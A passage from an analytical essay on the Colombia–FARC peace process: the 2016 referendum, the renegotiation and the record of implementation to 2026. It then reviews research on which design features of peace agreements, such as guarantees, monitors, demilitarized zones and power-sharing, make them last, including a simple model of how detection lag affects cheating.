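The government lost control of how the secret came out. Uribe, the leading opponent of the talks and by now Santos's political enemy, got hold of classified information and was the first to tell Colombians about them, on August 19. The government's first response was to deny it, according to Colombia Reports. Eight days later, after someone had leaked the agenda, Santos confirmed the talks in a speech that the Los Angeles Times covered in *Colombia leader discloses talks with FARC rebels* (2012).

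From October 2012 the negotiations were a front channel. The public knew the agenda, and the two sides announced partial agreements as they reached them, but the discussions stayed confidential. Santos avoided one mistake Israel had made at Oslo by giving seats on his delegation to a retired army general, a former police chief and a business leader. The United Nations and a Colombian university also held large public forums to collect proposals. The organizers tried to persuade right-leaning groups to attend, but they mostly stayed away, much as Ian Paisley's party had walked out of the talks in Belfast.

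The government put much less effort into persuading its own citizens. For years its defense minister attacked the FARC and the negotiations in language close to Uribe's, while the chief negotiator, Humberto de la Calle, explained the negotiations to the public almost alone. In an interview with Segura and Mechoulan, a diplomat described "eight years of demonization, three years of ambiguity, and six months of outreach".

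### The referendum of October 2, 2016

Santos and the FARC's leader signed the agreement in Cartagena on September 26, 2016, in front of almost 3,000 guests. The 297-page text promised rural reform and help for farmers who gave up growing coca, and it allowed the FARC to become a political party. Fighters who admitted their crimes could avoid prison.

No law required Santos to hold a referendum, but he wanted the public to approve the agreement. Polls predicted an easy win for yes. Six days after the ceremony, 50.2% voted no and 49.8% voted yes, a gap of 55,651 votes out of nearly 13 million. Only 37% of registered voters took part, so about 18% of the electorate voted for each side.

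The "No" campaign made several arguments. Some supporters thought any bargain with the FARC rewarded violence. Others objected to particular terms, especially the lenient punishments, or said the agreement threatened capitalism and democracy. Christian churches joined the campaign after a dispute over education ministry leaflets on the bullying of gay and transgender pupils. The leaflets had nothing to do with the FARC, but campaigners claimed the agreement would also change the traditional family.

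Juan Carlos Vélez, one of the "No" campaign's coordinators, later admitted to a journalist that it had used some misleading messages to make people angry. It told voters that Colombia would become like Venezuela, that former guerrillas would earn more than most workers, and that the government would cut pensions to pay them. The "Yes" campaign mainly urged people to read the agreement.

In Putnam's theory, voters compare a deal with no deal. Many Colombians may instead have compared it with a better deal. On the night of the vote, Uribe said the result was a call to improve the agreement, not to go back to war. Someone who believed this could sensibly vote no while preferring the agreement to more fighting. Putnam mentions this kind of tactical vote in a footnote but leaves it out of his analysis.

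### Why people voted no

Kreiman and Masullo (2020), in *Who Shot the Bullets*, tested whether people's experience of the war had affected their votes. They compared the "Yes" share in roughly 900 municipalities with the number of attacks each had suffered between 1988 and 2010, allowing for differences in poverty, population, coca growing and past voting. The total amount of violence made no difference, but it mattered who had committed it. They estimated that the "Yes" share was about 2.4 percentage points higher in a municipality with ten times as many FARC attacks as a similar one, and about 3 points lower in one with ten times as many attacks by right-wing paramilitaries and their successors.

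They argue that people who had suffered from the FARC expected the agreement to make them safer, while people living among the FARC's enemies expected no relief and feared reprisals. In Bojayá, where the FARC had committed some of its worst violence, 96% voted yes. In Ocaña, where paramilitary groups had been especially brutal, 30% did. Their interviews fit this account, though they say they have no systematic evidence about motives.

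Party politics had a much larger effect. In Kreiman and Masullo's results, the "Yes" vote was about 6 points higher in municipalities where Santos's share of the 2014 presidential vote had been 10 points higher. Dávalos, Morales and colleagues, in *Opposition Support and the Experience of Violence Explain the Colombian Peace Referendum*, used a different statistical method and also found that support for Uribe's party was the factor most closely linked to a low "Yes" vote. The 2014 election had itself turned largely on the peace talks, so a vote against Santos then may already have been a vote against the talks. These results therefore don't show that people ignored the agreement and voted only for or against Santos.

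Both studies compare places, which are an imperfect guide to how individuals voted. Political Violence at Glance's *War Dynamics and the “NO” Vote in the Colombian Referendum* reports that polling stations within a single municipality often produced opposite results.

Neither study measured whether the closed talks had put voters off. Segura and Mechoulan think they did. They argue that holding the talks in Havana protected the negotiators from Colombian politics, but left most Colombians feeling that the process had little to do with them and let false stories about the agreement spread. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on interviews with officials and experts, many of whom had wanted the "Yes" side to win. Voters had also known about the talks for four years, so the agreement cannot have shocked them the way Oslo shocked Israelis.

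"Yes" would have won Colombia's peace referendum if 27,826 people had switched sides. *Rejecting Peace* (Nygård and Weintraub, 2016) points to a hurricane on the coast and to low turnout. Either could have decided so close a vote, as could the leaflets or the secrecy. It is more telling that only half the voters supported an agreement to end a fifty-year war, and the research suggests that this had more to do with the long feud between Santos and Uribe than with the conduct of the talks.

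Santos's mistake also differs from the one in the invented example, because he had four years of public argument and opinion polls to go on and still misjudged what would pass at home. Open talks make such errors less likely but don't rule them out.

### A second agreement without a second vote

After the defeat, officials met the agreement's opponents and condensed their demands into 455 proposals. The government took these to Havana on October 22, and on November 12 it and the FARC announced a new text, which they said included most of what the "No" side had asked for. For instance, the FARC now had to hand over its assets to compensate victims. But its leaders could still run for office, which was one of their critics' main objections.

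The renegotiation was possible because the first agreement was not at the FARC's limit on the 0 to 100 scale. Putnam notes that a negotiator can put a trial agreement to a vote to prove that it won't pass at home. Santos had not meant to do this, but the referendum had the same effect and gave his negotiators a much better argument than any private warning. The FARC was also ready to stop fighting and had little to gain from going back to war.

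Uribe and the other leaders of the "No" campaign did not endorse the new text. Santos decided against a second referendum. He and the FARC signed the agreement at a modest ceremony in Bogotá on November 24 and sent it to Congress, where both chambers approved it within a week. The vote was 205 to 0 because the opponents had walked out.

### Did the defeat damage the agreement or save it?

It is easy to argue that the referendum did damage. The government lost the vote, then got the agreement approved by a legislature in which it had the votes. Opponents could then say that Santos had overruled the voters, and an election was due in 2018. Segura and Mechoulan expected the weak mandate to be a heavy burden. Some of the agreement's supporters agree that the referendum did harm. Gonzalez Posso, who has praised the agreement in dozens of articles, calls the referendum disastrous in the title of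 *A 10 AÑOS DEL DESASTROSO PLEBISCITO CONVOCADO POR JUAN MANUEL SANTOS* (2026). The polarization around the vote persisted ten years later, according to El Espectador's *Hace una década se le dijo “no” a un plebiscito* (2026).

Others can reply that the defeat forced the two sides to answer their critics and so improved the second text. The agreement also survived. About 85% of the more than 14,300 accredited former fighters were still living within the law in November 2026 (Navarro, 2026, *A diez años del Acuerdo de Paz*), although the government's other promises fared less well.

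The renegotiation clearly rescued the agreement, since the first text was no longer politically viable, but it is harder to show that it made the agreement more legitimate. The changes were supposed to win over the people who had voted no, but their leaders rejected the new text, and the voters never got to say whether it satisfied them. Uribe, among those leaders, had little reason to accept it, because opposing the agreement was working well for him.

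The damage from the referendum looks smaller compared with the alternatives. If "Yes" had won by the same margin, Santos would have had the backing of 18% of the electorate, and Uribe would almost certainly have kept campaigning. If Santos had gone straight to Congress in September, his opponents would have complained that he never asked the people. The country was already divided, but the referendum turned its doubts into an official defeat, which was worse than either alternative.

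### Is it safer to ask or to avoid asking?

People asked to approve a deal may vote on something else, such as whether they like the leader. A defeat is also public, so the other side learns exactly how weak its partner is, and opponents can cite the vote count for years. These risks are greatest when the vote comes at the end and people can only accept or reject a finished text. But a clear win helps a leader a great deal, as the 1998 referendum helped David Trimble.

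Leaders who avoid a vote only postpone the need for consent, because soldiers, officials and legislators can still refuse to carry out the deal. A successor can also drop it, as President Donald Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

Which risk is larger depends mostly on who has to act. Carter could end price controls by administrative order, so he did not need approval from Congress, which had blocked the same policy for years. Colombia's agreement needed new laws, so Santos would eventually have needed his legislature's approval, and the referendum was an extra hurdle.

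Leaders can also consult people early without giving them a vote. In the 1960s American negotiators promised to abolish a protectionist customs rule, and Congress refused to approve the change. A 1974 law guaranteed that Congress would vote on future trade deals as a whole, and it set up committees through which affected industries could speak to negotiators during the talks. Putnam thinks this worked partly because interest groups had to face the consequences of their own demands. But anyone a negotiator consults can leak, so this approach suits talks that are already public better than a backchannel.

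Putnam's theory and the Colombian case suggest that in informal deals generally, leaders will fail to deliver at least as often as they cheat, and the other side often won't be able to tell which has happened. The first sign of trouble will probably be a leader saying that the terms have become impossible at home. If the other side believes this and can make concessions, the two can renegotiate, as Santos and the FARC did. But they had a written text, and critics could list 455 changes they wanted. Two leaders with an unwritten understanding can adjust it more easily, but they can't show their critics what has changed, so the adjustment will win them little new support. An informal deal that meets serious opposition at home is therefore more likely to lapse quietly than to be revised and survive, unless some group at home wanted the same policy all along.

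## Why do signed commitments go unfulfilled?

The revised peace agreement that Colombia's Congress approved at the end of November 2016 gave the government and the FARC 578 commitments to carry out. Ten years later they had completed 36% of them, according to MercoPress' *Colombia's peace deal turns ten with 36% of its commitments fulfilled* (2026), though the size of the implementation gap depends on how one counts.

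### Counting kept promises

The 36% comes from the Kroc Institute, a peace research center at the University of Notre Dame. The agreement gave Kroc the job of designing a way to monitor it. Eurasia Review's *Understanding The Colombian Peace Agreement Implementation* describes how Kroc's researchers in Colombia collect evidence daily and score each commitment from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means nobody has started on the commitment, 1 means minimal progress, 2 means intermediate progress and 3 means it is complete.

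Kroc also runs the Peace Accords Matrix, a database for comparing peace agreements across countries. In *Annualized implementation data on comprehensive intrastate peace accords, 1989–2012*, Joshi, Quinn and Regan (2015) used it to track 51 kinds of provision, from ceasefires to land reform, in 34 agreements from civil wars. They recorded progress every year for up to ten years, so other researchers can see the order in which things happened. The database covers only comprehensive agreements, meaning those that the main warring parties negotiated and that address the issues behind the war.

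Colombia Peace (2020) reported Kroc's scores for November 2019. The May 2025 scores come from *Statement of Ángela María Ramírez Rincón* (2025), testimony to a US congressional commission by the head of Kroc's monitoring in Colombia.

| Date | Complete | Intermediate | Minimal | Not begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 25% | 15% | 36% | 24% |
| May 2025 | 34% | 20% | 37% | 9% |

By 2025 the parties had completed a third of their commitments and at least started on 91%, so a critic and a supporter could describe the same record very differently. The average score, which counts an intermediate commitment as two-thirds done, was 60%, up from 47% in 2019. All these figures weight every commitment equally, although setting up a committee is much easier than giving away three million hectares of land.

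The 36% figure is also probably out of date. Kroc's latest annual report only goes up to November 2025, according to ThinkND's *Launch of the Kroc Institute’s Tenth Report on Colombian Peace Accord Implementation* (2026), and Colombia has since elected a president who opposes the agreement.

### Does keeping promises keep the peace?

In a 2017 study using the Matrix data, Madhav Joshi and Jason Quinn found that the more of an agreement the parties had carried out, the longer peace lasted, both between the signatories and between the government and rebel groups that hadn't signed. Kroc Institute researchers also found that new dissident groups are less likely to form when implementation is strong, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Kroc Institute identifies Colombia's next steps in fourth peace implementation report*.

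However, the causation could run the other way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all agreements are between parties who are ready for peace. These parties carry out 80% of their promises, and 10% of their agreements end in a new war. The other parties carry out 40% of their promises, and half of their agreements end in war. A researcher would find that well-implemented agreements fail only a fifth as often, even if implementation did nothing to prevent war.

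Fighting also interrupts implementation directly, because surveyors can't measure farms in a battle zone. Annual scores show whether the shortfall or the fighting came first, but they are less helpful if a government sees a war coming and stops spending in advance.

In a 2008 study, Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson found that peace lasted longer when the parties carried out promises to share military power or territory, but they found no such benefit from sharing political office. They argue that sharing military power or territory requires sacrifice, so a party that does it probably means to keep the peace. If they are right, implementation is partly a sign of good intentions and not only a cause of peace.

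Colombia is a useful check on the statistics because it shows that slow implementation doesn't have to restart a war between the signatories. The parties left most of the peace agreement unfinished, yet most former FARC members never went back to war.

### What Colombia finished and what it didn't

The FARC disarmed in 2017, and that year Colombia had its lowest homicide rate in more than three decades. Eighteen months into the peace agreement, work had begun on 61% of the commitments, which the Kroc Institute called an average pace compared with the 34 agreements in its database.

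Ramírez Rincón says the chapters of Colombia's peace agreement on rural reform, political participation and illegal drugs have fallen behind. *Advancing from Partial Peace in Colombia*, published by Foreign Policy in Focus during Gustavo Petro's presidency (2022–2026), reported that the provisions for Indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities, which run throughout the agreement, were only 13% complete.

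Land reform shows the scale of the problem. Colombia's government promised to give three million hectares to farmers with little or no land within 12 years. By June 2026 it had delivered almost 370,000, and the recipients had full legal title to only 114,000 of those, according to the United Nations (2026). Colombia's Comptroller estimates that the job will take about 400 years at the current pace. The UN's figures imply about 70 more years, or 240 counting only land with full title, so the Comptroller must be using a stricter count or a slower recent pace.

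Other parts of the rural program have gone better. The plans for electricity and internet connections are more than 79% complete, while those for irrigation, technical advice and large-scale registration of land titles average 19%. In March 2026 Petro signed a law creating special courts for land disputes. The courts need a second law setting out their procedures, but Congress ended its session in June without passing it.

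Rural poverty, by a broad measure that includes things like schooling and housing, fell from 38.6% in 2018 to 22.4% in 2025, most of the way to the agreement's goal of halving it in 15 years. Since the government had delivered so little land, much of the improvement presumably had other causes.

### Why the rest stalled

Some of the delay was predictable, since Kroc's comparisons show that social reforms generally take longer than security measures. Issuing a land title requires a survey, a registry, a budget and often a judge, while a guerrilla can hand over a rifle in an afternoon. The agreement's official timetable also runs for 15 years, so more than one president has to carry it out, because Colombian presidents can serve no more than four years in a row.

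The timetable also weakened the FARC's position. The FARC made its largest concession, disarmament, in the first year, while the government's largest concessions were due over the following decade. Once the guerrillas had disarmed, the government had less to lose by delaying, which is a clear example of the commitment problem. The FARC's successor party could not make up for this in Congress. The agreement guaranteed it ten seats for two terms, but it won none in March 2026, when it had to compete without that guarantee, according to a United Nations report (2026).

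Colombia's change of government also mattered. Iván Duque won the 2018 election after promising to change the peace agreement with the FARC. In 2019 he objected to parts of a law governing the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the court that tries former guerrillas and soldiers. Congress and the Constitutional Court rejected his objections, but the dispute lasted months.

Hostile presidents can't be the whole explanation, though. According to Kroc figures reported by Prensa Latina, the share of completed commitments rose from 25% to 30% between November 2019 and November 2021, under Duque. It then took three and a half years, mostly under Petro, who supported the agreement, to reach 34%. The most likely reason is that officials had already done the easier tasks. If the average pace since 2019 continues, about 45% of commitments will be complete when the 15 years end in 2031.

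Money was short throughout. Isacson's *A Long Way to Go* points out that spending had fallen behind the 15-year target by the fifth anniversary. The pandemic had also taken up the government's attention for nearly 18 months by then. In February 2026 the agency that helps former fighters ran short of funds and stopped paying a monthly allowance to about 2,600 who had formal jobs.

### Armed groups in the FARC's old territory

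When the FARC disarmed, it left large areas where it had been the only real authority. Other groups moved in before the state did. The National Liberation Army (ELN), FARC dissidents and the Clan del Golfo, a drug-trafficking organization, now fight over cocaine routes, gold mines and border crossings. The armed forces estimate these groups' combined strength at about 29,000, up from 13,000 in 2022.

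The head of the UN mission, Miroslav Jenča, told the Security Council in July that violence was worst where the agreement and the state had made the least headway, according to Global Issues' *Colombia* (2026). Roads and land titles probably help prevent violence, but violence probably also holds back progress, because armed groups keep officials away and have threatened some farmers who received land.

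Former fighters have been easy targets. Colombia's Ombudsman counts 521 killed since the signing, almost 4% of those who disarmed. The UN's count was 493 in late June. Armed groups have also pressed former fighters to take up arms again and extorted money from their businesses. By June 2026, prosecutors had won 109 convictions for attacks on former fighters, but only five were of people who had ordered the attacks.

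Most of the evidence suggests that the government failed to protect former guerrillas, rather than that it planned to kill them. Even so, they have reason to be suspicious. During an earlier peace process in the 1980s, the FARC helped found a political party, the Patriotic Union. Paramilitaries, sometimes working with state agents, murdered thousands of its members.

### Total Peace

Petro had been a guerrilla in his youth. His "Total Peace" policy was to negotiate with all the remaining armed groups at about the same time. On New Year's Eve 2022 he announced a ceasefire with five groups, including the ELN. Within days the ELN said it had not agreed to one, and the government had to suspend its ceasefire with the group almost immediately.

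The two sides later agreed on a real ceasefire, which lasted a year. According to The Rio Times' *Colombia Peace Process 2026*, the talks collapsed in January 2025 after an ELN offensive in Catatumbo, near the Venezuelan border, and the largest dissident faction, led by Iván Mordisco, also broke off its negotiations. That April, the UN reported seeing no "tangible results" from Petro's Total Peace policy (Freixes, 2025, *UN Questions Progress of Petro's Total Peace Policy in Colombia*). A few results came later, such as the disarmament of 99 members of one dissident group in June 2026, seven weeks before Petro left office.

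Petro's critics say that armed groups used the ceasefires to recruit. The groups' membership more than doubled during his presidency, which is consistent with that claim. But drugs and gold also paid for recruits, and cocaine production rose by 53% in 2023, so nobody can say how much the groups would have grown without the ceasefires.

The record of the 2016 agreement may have hurt these talks as well. Joshi and Quinn point out in "Watch and Learn" that when several groups fight one government, each can watch how it treats the others. An ELN commander deciding whether to disarm would have seen that hundreds of former FARC members had been murdered and that most of the promised land had not been delivered.

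### The FARC leaders who went back to war

On August 29, 2019, Iván Márquez, who had led the FARC's negotiators in Havana, appeared in a video with armed men and women and announced a return to war. He accused the state of betraying the peace agreement and cited the murders of former fighters and community leaders. Jesús Santrich, another negotiator, was beside him. Rodrigo Londoño, who had signed the agreement for the FARC, condemned them, and their party expelled them.

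The complaint about murders was accurate, but both men had a more personal reason to leave. Colombian police had arrested Santrich in April 2018 on a US charge of conspiring to export cocaine. Márquez left Bogotá soon afterwards and never took his Senate seat. Santrich disappeared in June 2019, a few weeks after his release.

The agreement protected FARC members from extradition for crimes committed before it took effect, but Santrich was accused of a more recent conspiracy. The Special Jurisdiction for Peace ruled that it had not received enough evidence to tell when the conduct took place, and it blocked his extradition. Prosecutors saw Santrich as a trafficker using the agreement for protection, while Márquez took the arrest as proof that the state would use drug charges to get around its promises.

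### The government elected in 2026

Abelardo de la Espriella won the presidential runoff on June 21, 2026, with 49.6% of the vote to 48.7% for Iván Cepeda, who wanted to continue Petro's approach. De la Espriella had said during the campaign that he would abolish the Special Jurisdiction "with a signature" if he could, according to Il Post's *Dieci anni dopo, l'accordo di pace in Colombia sta funzionando poco* (2026). He can't, because a 2017 constitutional amendment requires every government to carry out the peace agreement in good faith until three full presidential terms have passed, which will be in August 2030.

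The president has cut the court's funding instead. Il Post reports that the court lost about €50 million, gave up its offices and reduced its protection for witnesses and judges. The unit that searches for missing people lost 22% of its budget. He also closed the peace commissioner's office and the implementation unit, and gave most of their work to a new security commissioner.

De la Espriella broke off the talks with armed groups, declared them terrorists and stepped up military attacks. In August he announced that "absolutely nobody is authorized" to communicate with them, according to a column in Indepaz's *Acuerdos y Hechos de Paz*. This rule would make it risky to carry messages to guerrillas, as Henry Acosta did before the 2016 agreement.

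It will also be harder to see how far implementation has slipped, because UN monitors no longer cover two of the areas where the state is furthest behind. In October 2025 the Security Council removed two tasks from the UN mission, including monitoring the provisions for ethnic communities, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2798* (2025). A year later, at the new government's request and with American support, the mission also lost the task of monitoring rural reform.

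Assessments on the tenth anniversary of Colombia's peace agreement with the FARC mostly followed the speakers' existing positions. Crónica del Quindío's *ONU califica como éxito el acuerdo de paz en Colombia* (2026) reported that Jenča had already called the agreement a success. De la Espriella called it a "false peace", while Juan Manuel Santos, who signed it, blamed the failure to carry it out. The Ombudsman's review, covered in Las2orillas' *A 10 años del Acuerdo de Paz* (2026), is more useful because it separates two results. It found that former fighters' return to civilian life had progressed while security had deteriorated. The agreement largely ended the FARC's own war but did not bring peace to the places where that war had been worst.

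### How delay on one side excuses the other

An agreement can decay even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose each of two parties keeps the same share of its promises as it sees the other keep, but overlooks a tenth of what the other does. The first party does everything it promised. The second sees 90% of this and does 90% in return. The first then sees 81%, and so on. After six responses, compliance has fallen to 53%, though each party believes it has been matching the other.

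The decline would never start if each side ignored shortfalls of up to 10%. But a party that knows about this tolerance can cheat by 10% every time.

In Colombia the cycle was less symmetrical because the FARC could not take back its weapons a few at a time. Former fighters who lost faith in the state could complain, drift away or join an armed group. Violence by those who kept fighting, or returned to it, then became an argument against the whole agreement. De la Espriella has described the 2016 deal as one with "narcoterrorists", although most of the people who signed up to it have kept their commitments. The dissidents' violence harms these people directly, as targets, and indirectly, when programs they benefit from lose funding.

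People who leave an agreement nearly always blame the other side's breaches, so the accusation alone is weak evidence of why they left. The order of events is better evidence. Mordisco refused to disarm in mid-2016, before there was a final agreement to break, so a breach cannot have been his original reason. He may well have later recruited people who did feel betrayed.

Thousands of other former fighters suffered the same breach as Márquez, with the same delays and dangers, and most of them stayed. The delays alone therefore don't explain his decision, and the threat of extradition, which few others faced, probably mattered more. This comparison can be unfair to people in the most dangerous areas, who may leave because their situation is worse.

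A party with a real grievance can usually say what would settle it, and it has a reason to keep its other promises in the meantime. For example, the former fighters who objected to losing their allowance in 2026 asked for a slower transition and remained in the program. De la Espriella, by contrast, objects to the terms of the agreement, especially its lenient sentences, and would still object if every former guerrilla complied fully. A president may campaign on that view, but it is not a response to a breach by the FARC.

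None of these tests is conclusive. A leader who wants to leave for selfish reasons can still have a true complaint, as Márquez seems to have had, and the other side then has to fix the breach even if that won't bring him back.

### How an informal deal would fall short

The parties to any informal deal will probably begin with the promises that are cheap, quick and easy to announce. Promises that require them to spend money or give up power will slip. A party that makes its main concession first should expect the other side to slow down. A new leader who dislikes the deal is more likely to cut its staff and budget than to renounce it.

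Colombians have a list of 578 commitments to refer to when they disagree. The parties to an oral or vague understanding may disagree about what they promised, as Petro and the ELN did within days. Each will remember its own efforts better than the other's and see ordinary delays as bad faith. After a few years, the most likely result is that both sides still say they honor the deal but neither fully carries it out. If one side eventually walks away, it will probably cite a real breach, whether or not that was its reason for leaving.

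## Which design features made agreements last?

Of 216 peace agreements signed between 1975 and 2011, 58% stopped the violence for at least five years, according to a count cited in Sean Kane's *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (2019). Kane, who has worked on mediation for the United Nations, reviewed two decades of statistical research on whether the terms of agreements help explain which ones last.

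Design features such as monitors and buffer zones may not make agreements last. Sides that mean to keep the peace will happily accept them and others will ignore them, so the text may only reflect what the parties already intended. To test this, researchers compare agreements with and without a given feature while allowing for how hard each peace was to keep. Nearly all count an agreement as a success if fighting doesn't resume.

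### Third-party guarantees

Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20% of civil wars did. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, attributes the difference to disarmament. States that make peace keep their armies, so a state whose partner breaks the agreement can still defend itself roughly as well as before. A government and its rebels have to merge or disband their forces, after which neither can defend itself or punish a breach. They may therefore be afraid to disarm even when they have settled every other issue.

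An outside power can solve this commitment problem by protecting both sides until a new army and government exist. Walter thinks the promise is believable only if the guarantor has its own stake in the outcome, has enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and shows its resolve, for example by putting troops where an attack would hit them. In Zimbabwe in 1979, Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops, some of whom stayed with the rebels where they gathered to demobilize. The rebel leader Robert Mugabe later called their presence "really vital" because it kept the Rhodesian army from attacking.

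Walter studied 41 civil wars, 17 of which reached formal talks. A third party guaranteed a settlement in six of those 17, and all six settlements held. Only two of the other 11 wars ended in a lasting settlement. If guarantees made no difference, the chance of a split this lopsided would be about 1 in 440. The two settlements that lasted without a guarantee, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit her theory because the parties there had no organized armies to disband.

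Other explanations predicted success less well. Long and deadly wars were more likely to produce talks, but neither a war's length nor its death toll predicted whether the talks would succeed. A military stalemate helped somewhat. Half of the successful settlements had no mediator.

But the perfect record partly reflects how Walter coded her cases. She counted large foreign armies as a guarantee "if they brought peace", so these guarantees could not fail. She also counted Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, although most histories date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. If Lebanon counts as a failure, guarantees worked in five of six cases, and the odds of seeing a pattern this strong by chance rise to about 1 in 57. In Chad in 1979, the parties were promised a neutral African force that did not arrive on schedule, and the war resumed. Walter treats this as a war without a guarantee.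 Her results therefore describe guarantees that outsiders delivered, and parties about to sign can't be sure that theirs will be delivered.

The guarantees also varied in strength. In Sudan in 1972, Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia offered little more than his word that returning southern rebels would be safe, but the agreement gave the south its own government and half the posts in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 settlement did little more than create a four-man coalition cabinet, but 14,000 American troops backed it. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that parties need less outside protection when the terms leave them able to protect themselves. Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, argues that warring parties need both a security guarantee and a guaranteed share of power before they will carry out a settlement.

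Kane lists six later studies that also found that guarantees help. Research on peacekeeping was more divided at first. Fortna's *Does peacekeeping work* describes three studies that compared countries with and without peacekeepers. One found that peace lasted longer with them, another found no effect, and a third found that only some kinds of peacekeeping worked. Caplan's *Why Peace endures* (2017) reports that Fortna's own research found that UN peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed civil war by about half between the end of the Cold War and 1999, and names four later studies that support her. As a rough guide, halving the risk at every point in time would raise a 58% chance of five years' peace to about 76%.

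### Buffer zones, monitors and joint commissions

Two states at peace rarely have a higher authority to enforce their agreement, so they have to find other ways to make cheating harder or less attractive. Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) examines which of these work. According to Kane, it covers 48 ceasefires in interstate wars that ended between 1946 and 1997.

Fortna thinks fighting resumes for three reasons: one side sees a gain in attacking, one side wrongly fears that the other is about to attack, or an accident escalates. A demilitarized zone helps with all three. An army that has to cross empty ground loses the advantage of surprise, the other side can see it coming, and patrols are less likely to run into each other. Monitors mainly reduce false fears. A joint commission, in which officers from both sides investigate alleged violations, gives them a place to raise an incident before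 anyone retaliates.

The Korean armistice of 1953 created a demilitarized zone and a joint commission. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the zone during a quarrel over trimming a tree. North Korea's leader sent a message of regret through the commission, and within weeks the two sides agreed to separate their guards in the area where they had mixed. American troops had also gone back in force to cut the tree down, so the commission was not the only restraint on the two sides.

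Fortna used hazard analysis, a method that estimates the risk that a peace still in force will end at any given moment. After allowing for the cost of the war, the balance of power and how decisively one side had won, she found that peace lasted longer under stronger agreements. She singles out demilitarized zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeeping and joint commissions. In her book *Peace Time*, she combines the statistics with case studies and concludes that strong agreements "markedly lessen the risk of further war".

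With only 48 ceasefires, it is hard to separate the effects of measures that tend to appear together, so the evidence that strong agreements last longer is better than the evidence for any one measure. The findings are still the most relevant ones for rival states, because neither side had to give up its army.

### Why faster detection makes a deal easier to keep

A simple model shows how much the speed of detection can matter. Two parties have a deal that runs for an unlimited number of periods, such as months. Each gets a payoff of R in any period when both comply. A party that cheats undetected gets a larger payoff, T. Once the other side finds out, the deal collapses for good and the cheater gets a payoff of P, which is smaller than R, in every later period.

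Parties care less about the distant future, so each period counts d times as much as the one before it, where d is between 0 and 1. Cheating stays hidden for k periods.

One point per period forever is then worth 1/(1 − d). The first k periods make up a share of 1 − d^k of that total, and all the later periods make up the remaining d^k. The party's two options are therefore worth:

- complying: R/(1 − d)
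- cheating: [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k]/(1 − d)

Complying pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − (T − P) × d^k, which rearranges to:

**d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

The top of the fraction is what a cheater gains in each hidden period, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls when the other side finds out. Because d is less than 1, d^k shrinks as k grows, so a long enough delay in detection always makes cheating worthwhile.

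Suppose T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and d is 0.9. The fraction is then 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, the deal survives a detection lag of six periods but not seven. Complying is worth 30 points in total. Cheating is worth 14 if the other side notices after one period, 28.7 after six and 30.9 after seven.

The longest lag the deal can survive also depends on the other numbers:

| Change from the example | Longest lag the deal survives |
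|---|---|
| None | 6 periods |
| The party cares less about the future (d = 0.8) | 3 periods |
| Cheating is more tempting (T = 9) | 2 periods |
| Collapse hurts the cheater more (P = −1) | 10 periods |

A harsher penalty can make up for slow detection, up to a point. Most of the design features in this research change k, T or P. Monitors shorten the time it takes to detect cheating (k), a demilitarized zone lowers the payoff from cheating (T) by making a surprise attack less profitable, and a guarantor who punishes the cheater lowers the cheater's payoff after detection (P).

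The model assumes that the victim can still respond. If a party can destroy its disarmed rival before anyone reacts, as in Fearon's story of the gunslingers, it never faces P. This is why settlements in the civil wars Walter studied needed troops as well as observers.

The model also assumes that nobody makes a false accusation. If there is a 5% chance after each period that a false alarm ends the deal, the value of complying falls from 30 to about 24, and cheating becomes relatively more attractive. Monitors who report quickly but are often wrong could make a deal less stable. A joint commission that checks reports before anyone acts on them may be worth the slightly longer delay.

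### Power-sharing

Outside troops eventually go home, and whoever controls the state can then turn it on former enemies. Power-sharing is supposed to prevent this by making sure that no group controls everything. Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, distinguish four dimensions of it:

- political, such as Bosnia's three-person presidency, with one member from each main ethnic group
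- territorial, such as self-government for a region
- military, such as merging rebel troops into the national army
- economic, such as dividing the revenue from natural resources

"Institutionalizing Peace," a 2003 paper by Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie, analyzed 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. Settlements could share political, military, territorial and economic power, and the more of these dimensions an agreement covered, the more likely peace was to last. A later book by Hartzell and Hoddie found that the strongest settlements covered all four.

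Hoddie (2014) argues in *Managing Conflict after Civil War* that different power-sharing provisions can support each other, since a minority party with its own money can compete better in elections, and that having several provides insurance in case one fails. Hoddie and Hartzell studied 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that promised military power-sharing, and the parties fully carried out that promise in only half of them. If each of four dimensions of power-sharing had an independent 50% chance of working, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would work. In practice the chance is lower, because a government that breaks one promise is more likely to break the others.

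Hoddie's last explanation is that agreeing to share power signals sincerity, because it exposes leaders to accusations of selling out, which someone planning to cheat would rather avoid. But *The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements* (2009) argues that provisions that burden the government shorten an agreement's life, because they give it a reason to renege. Both arguments could be right, because a sacrifice made at the signing shows that leaders are sincere, while a continuing burden tempts them or their successors to stop complying.

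It is also unclear which dimensions of power-sharing matter. Hartzell and Hoddie tested the military, territorial, political and economic dimensions separately in 2005 and found an effect only for the first two. The political result surprised them, but it is easy to explain in hindsight, since troops or territory help a group resist an attack in a way that a couple of ministries don't. Most later studies that Kane reviews support these findings. Northern Ireland also fits the pattern, as peace there has outlasted repeated collapses of the power-sharing executive.

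*Fostering Peace After Civil War* (Mattes and Savun, 2009) reached a different result with data on agreements from 1945 to 2005. It identified political power-sharing as the most promising of the provisions meant to reassure the parties. Researchers may disagree partly because "political power-sharing" covers many different provisions, from cabinet seats to voting rules. Philip Martin's 2013 study, for instance, found no effect for shared executives or minority vetoes, and found some effect for provisions about the legislature only in some of his models.

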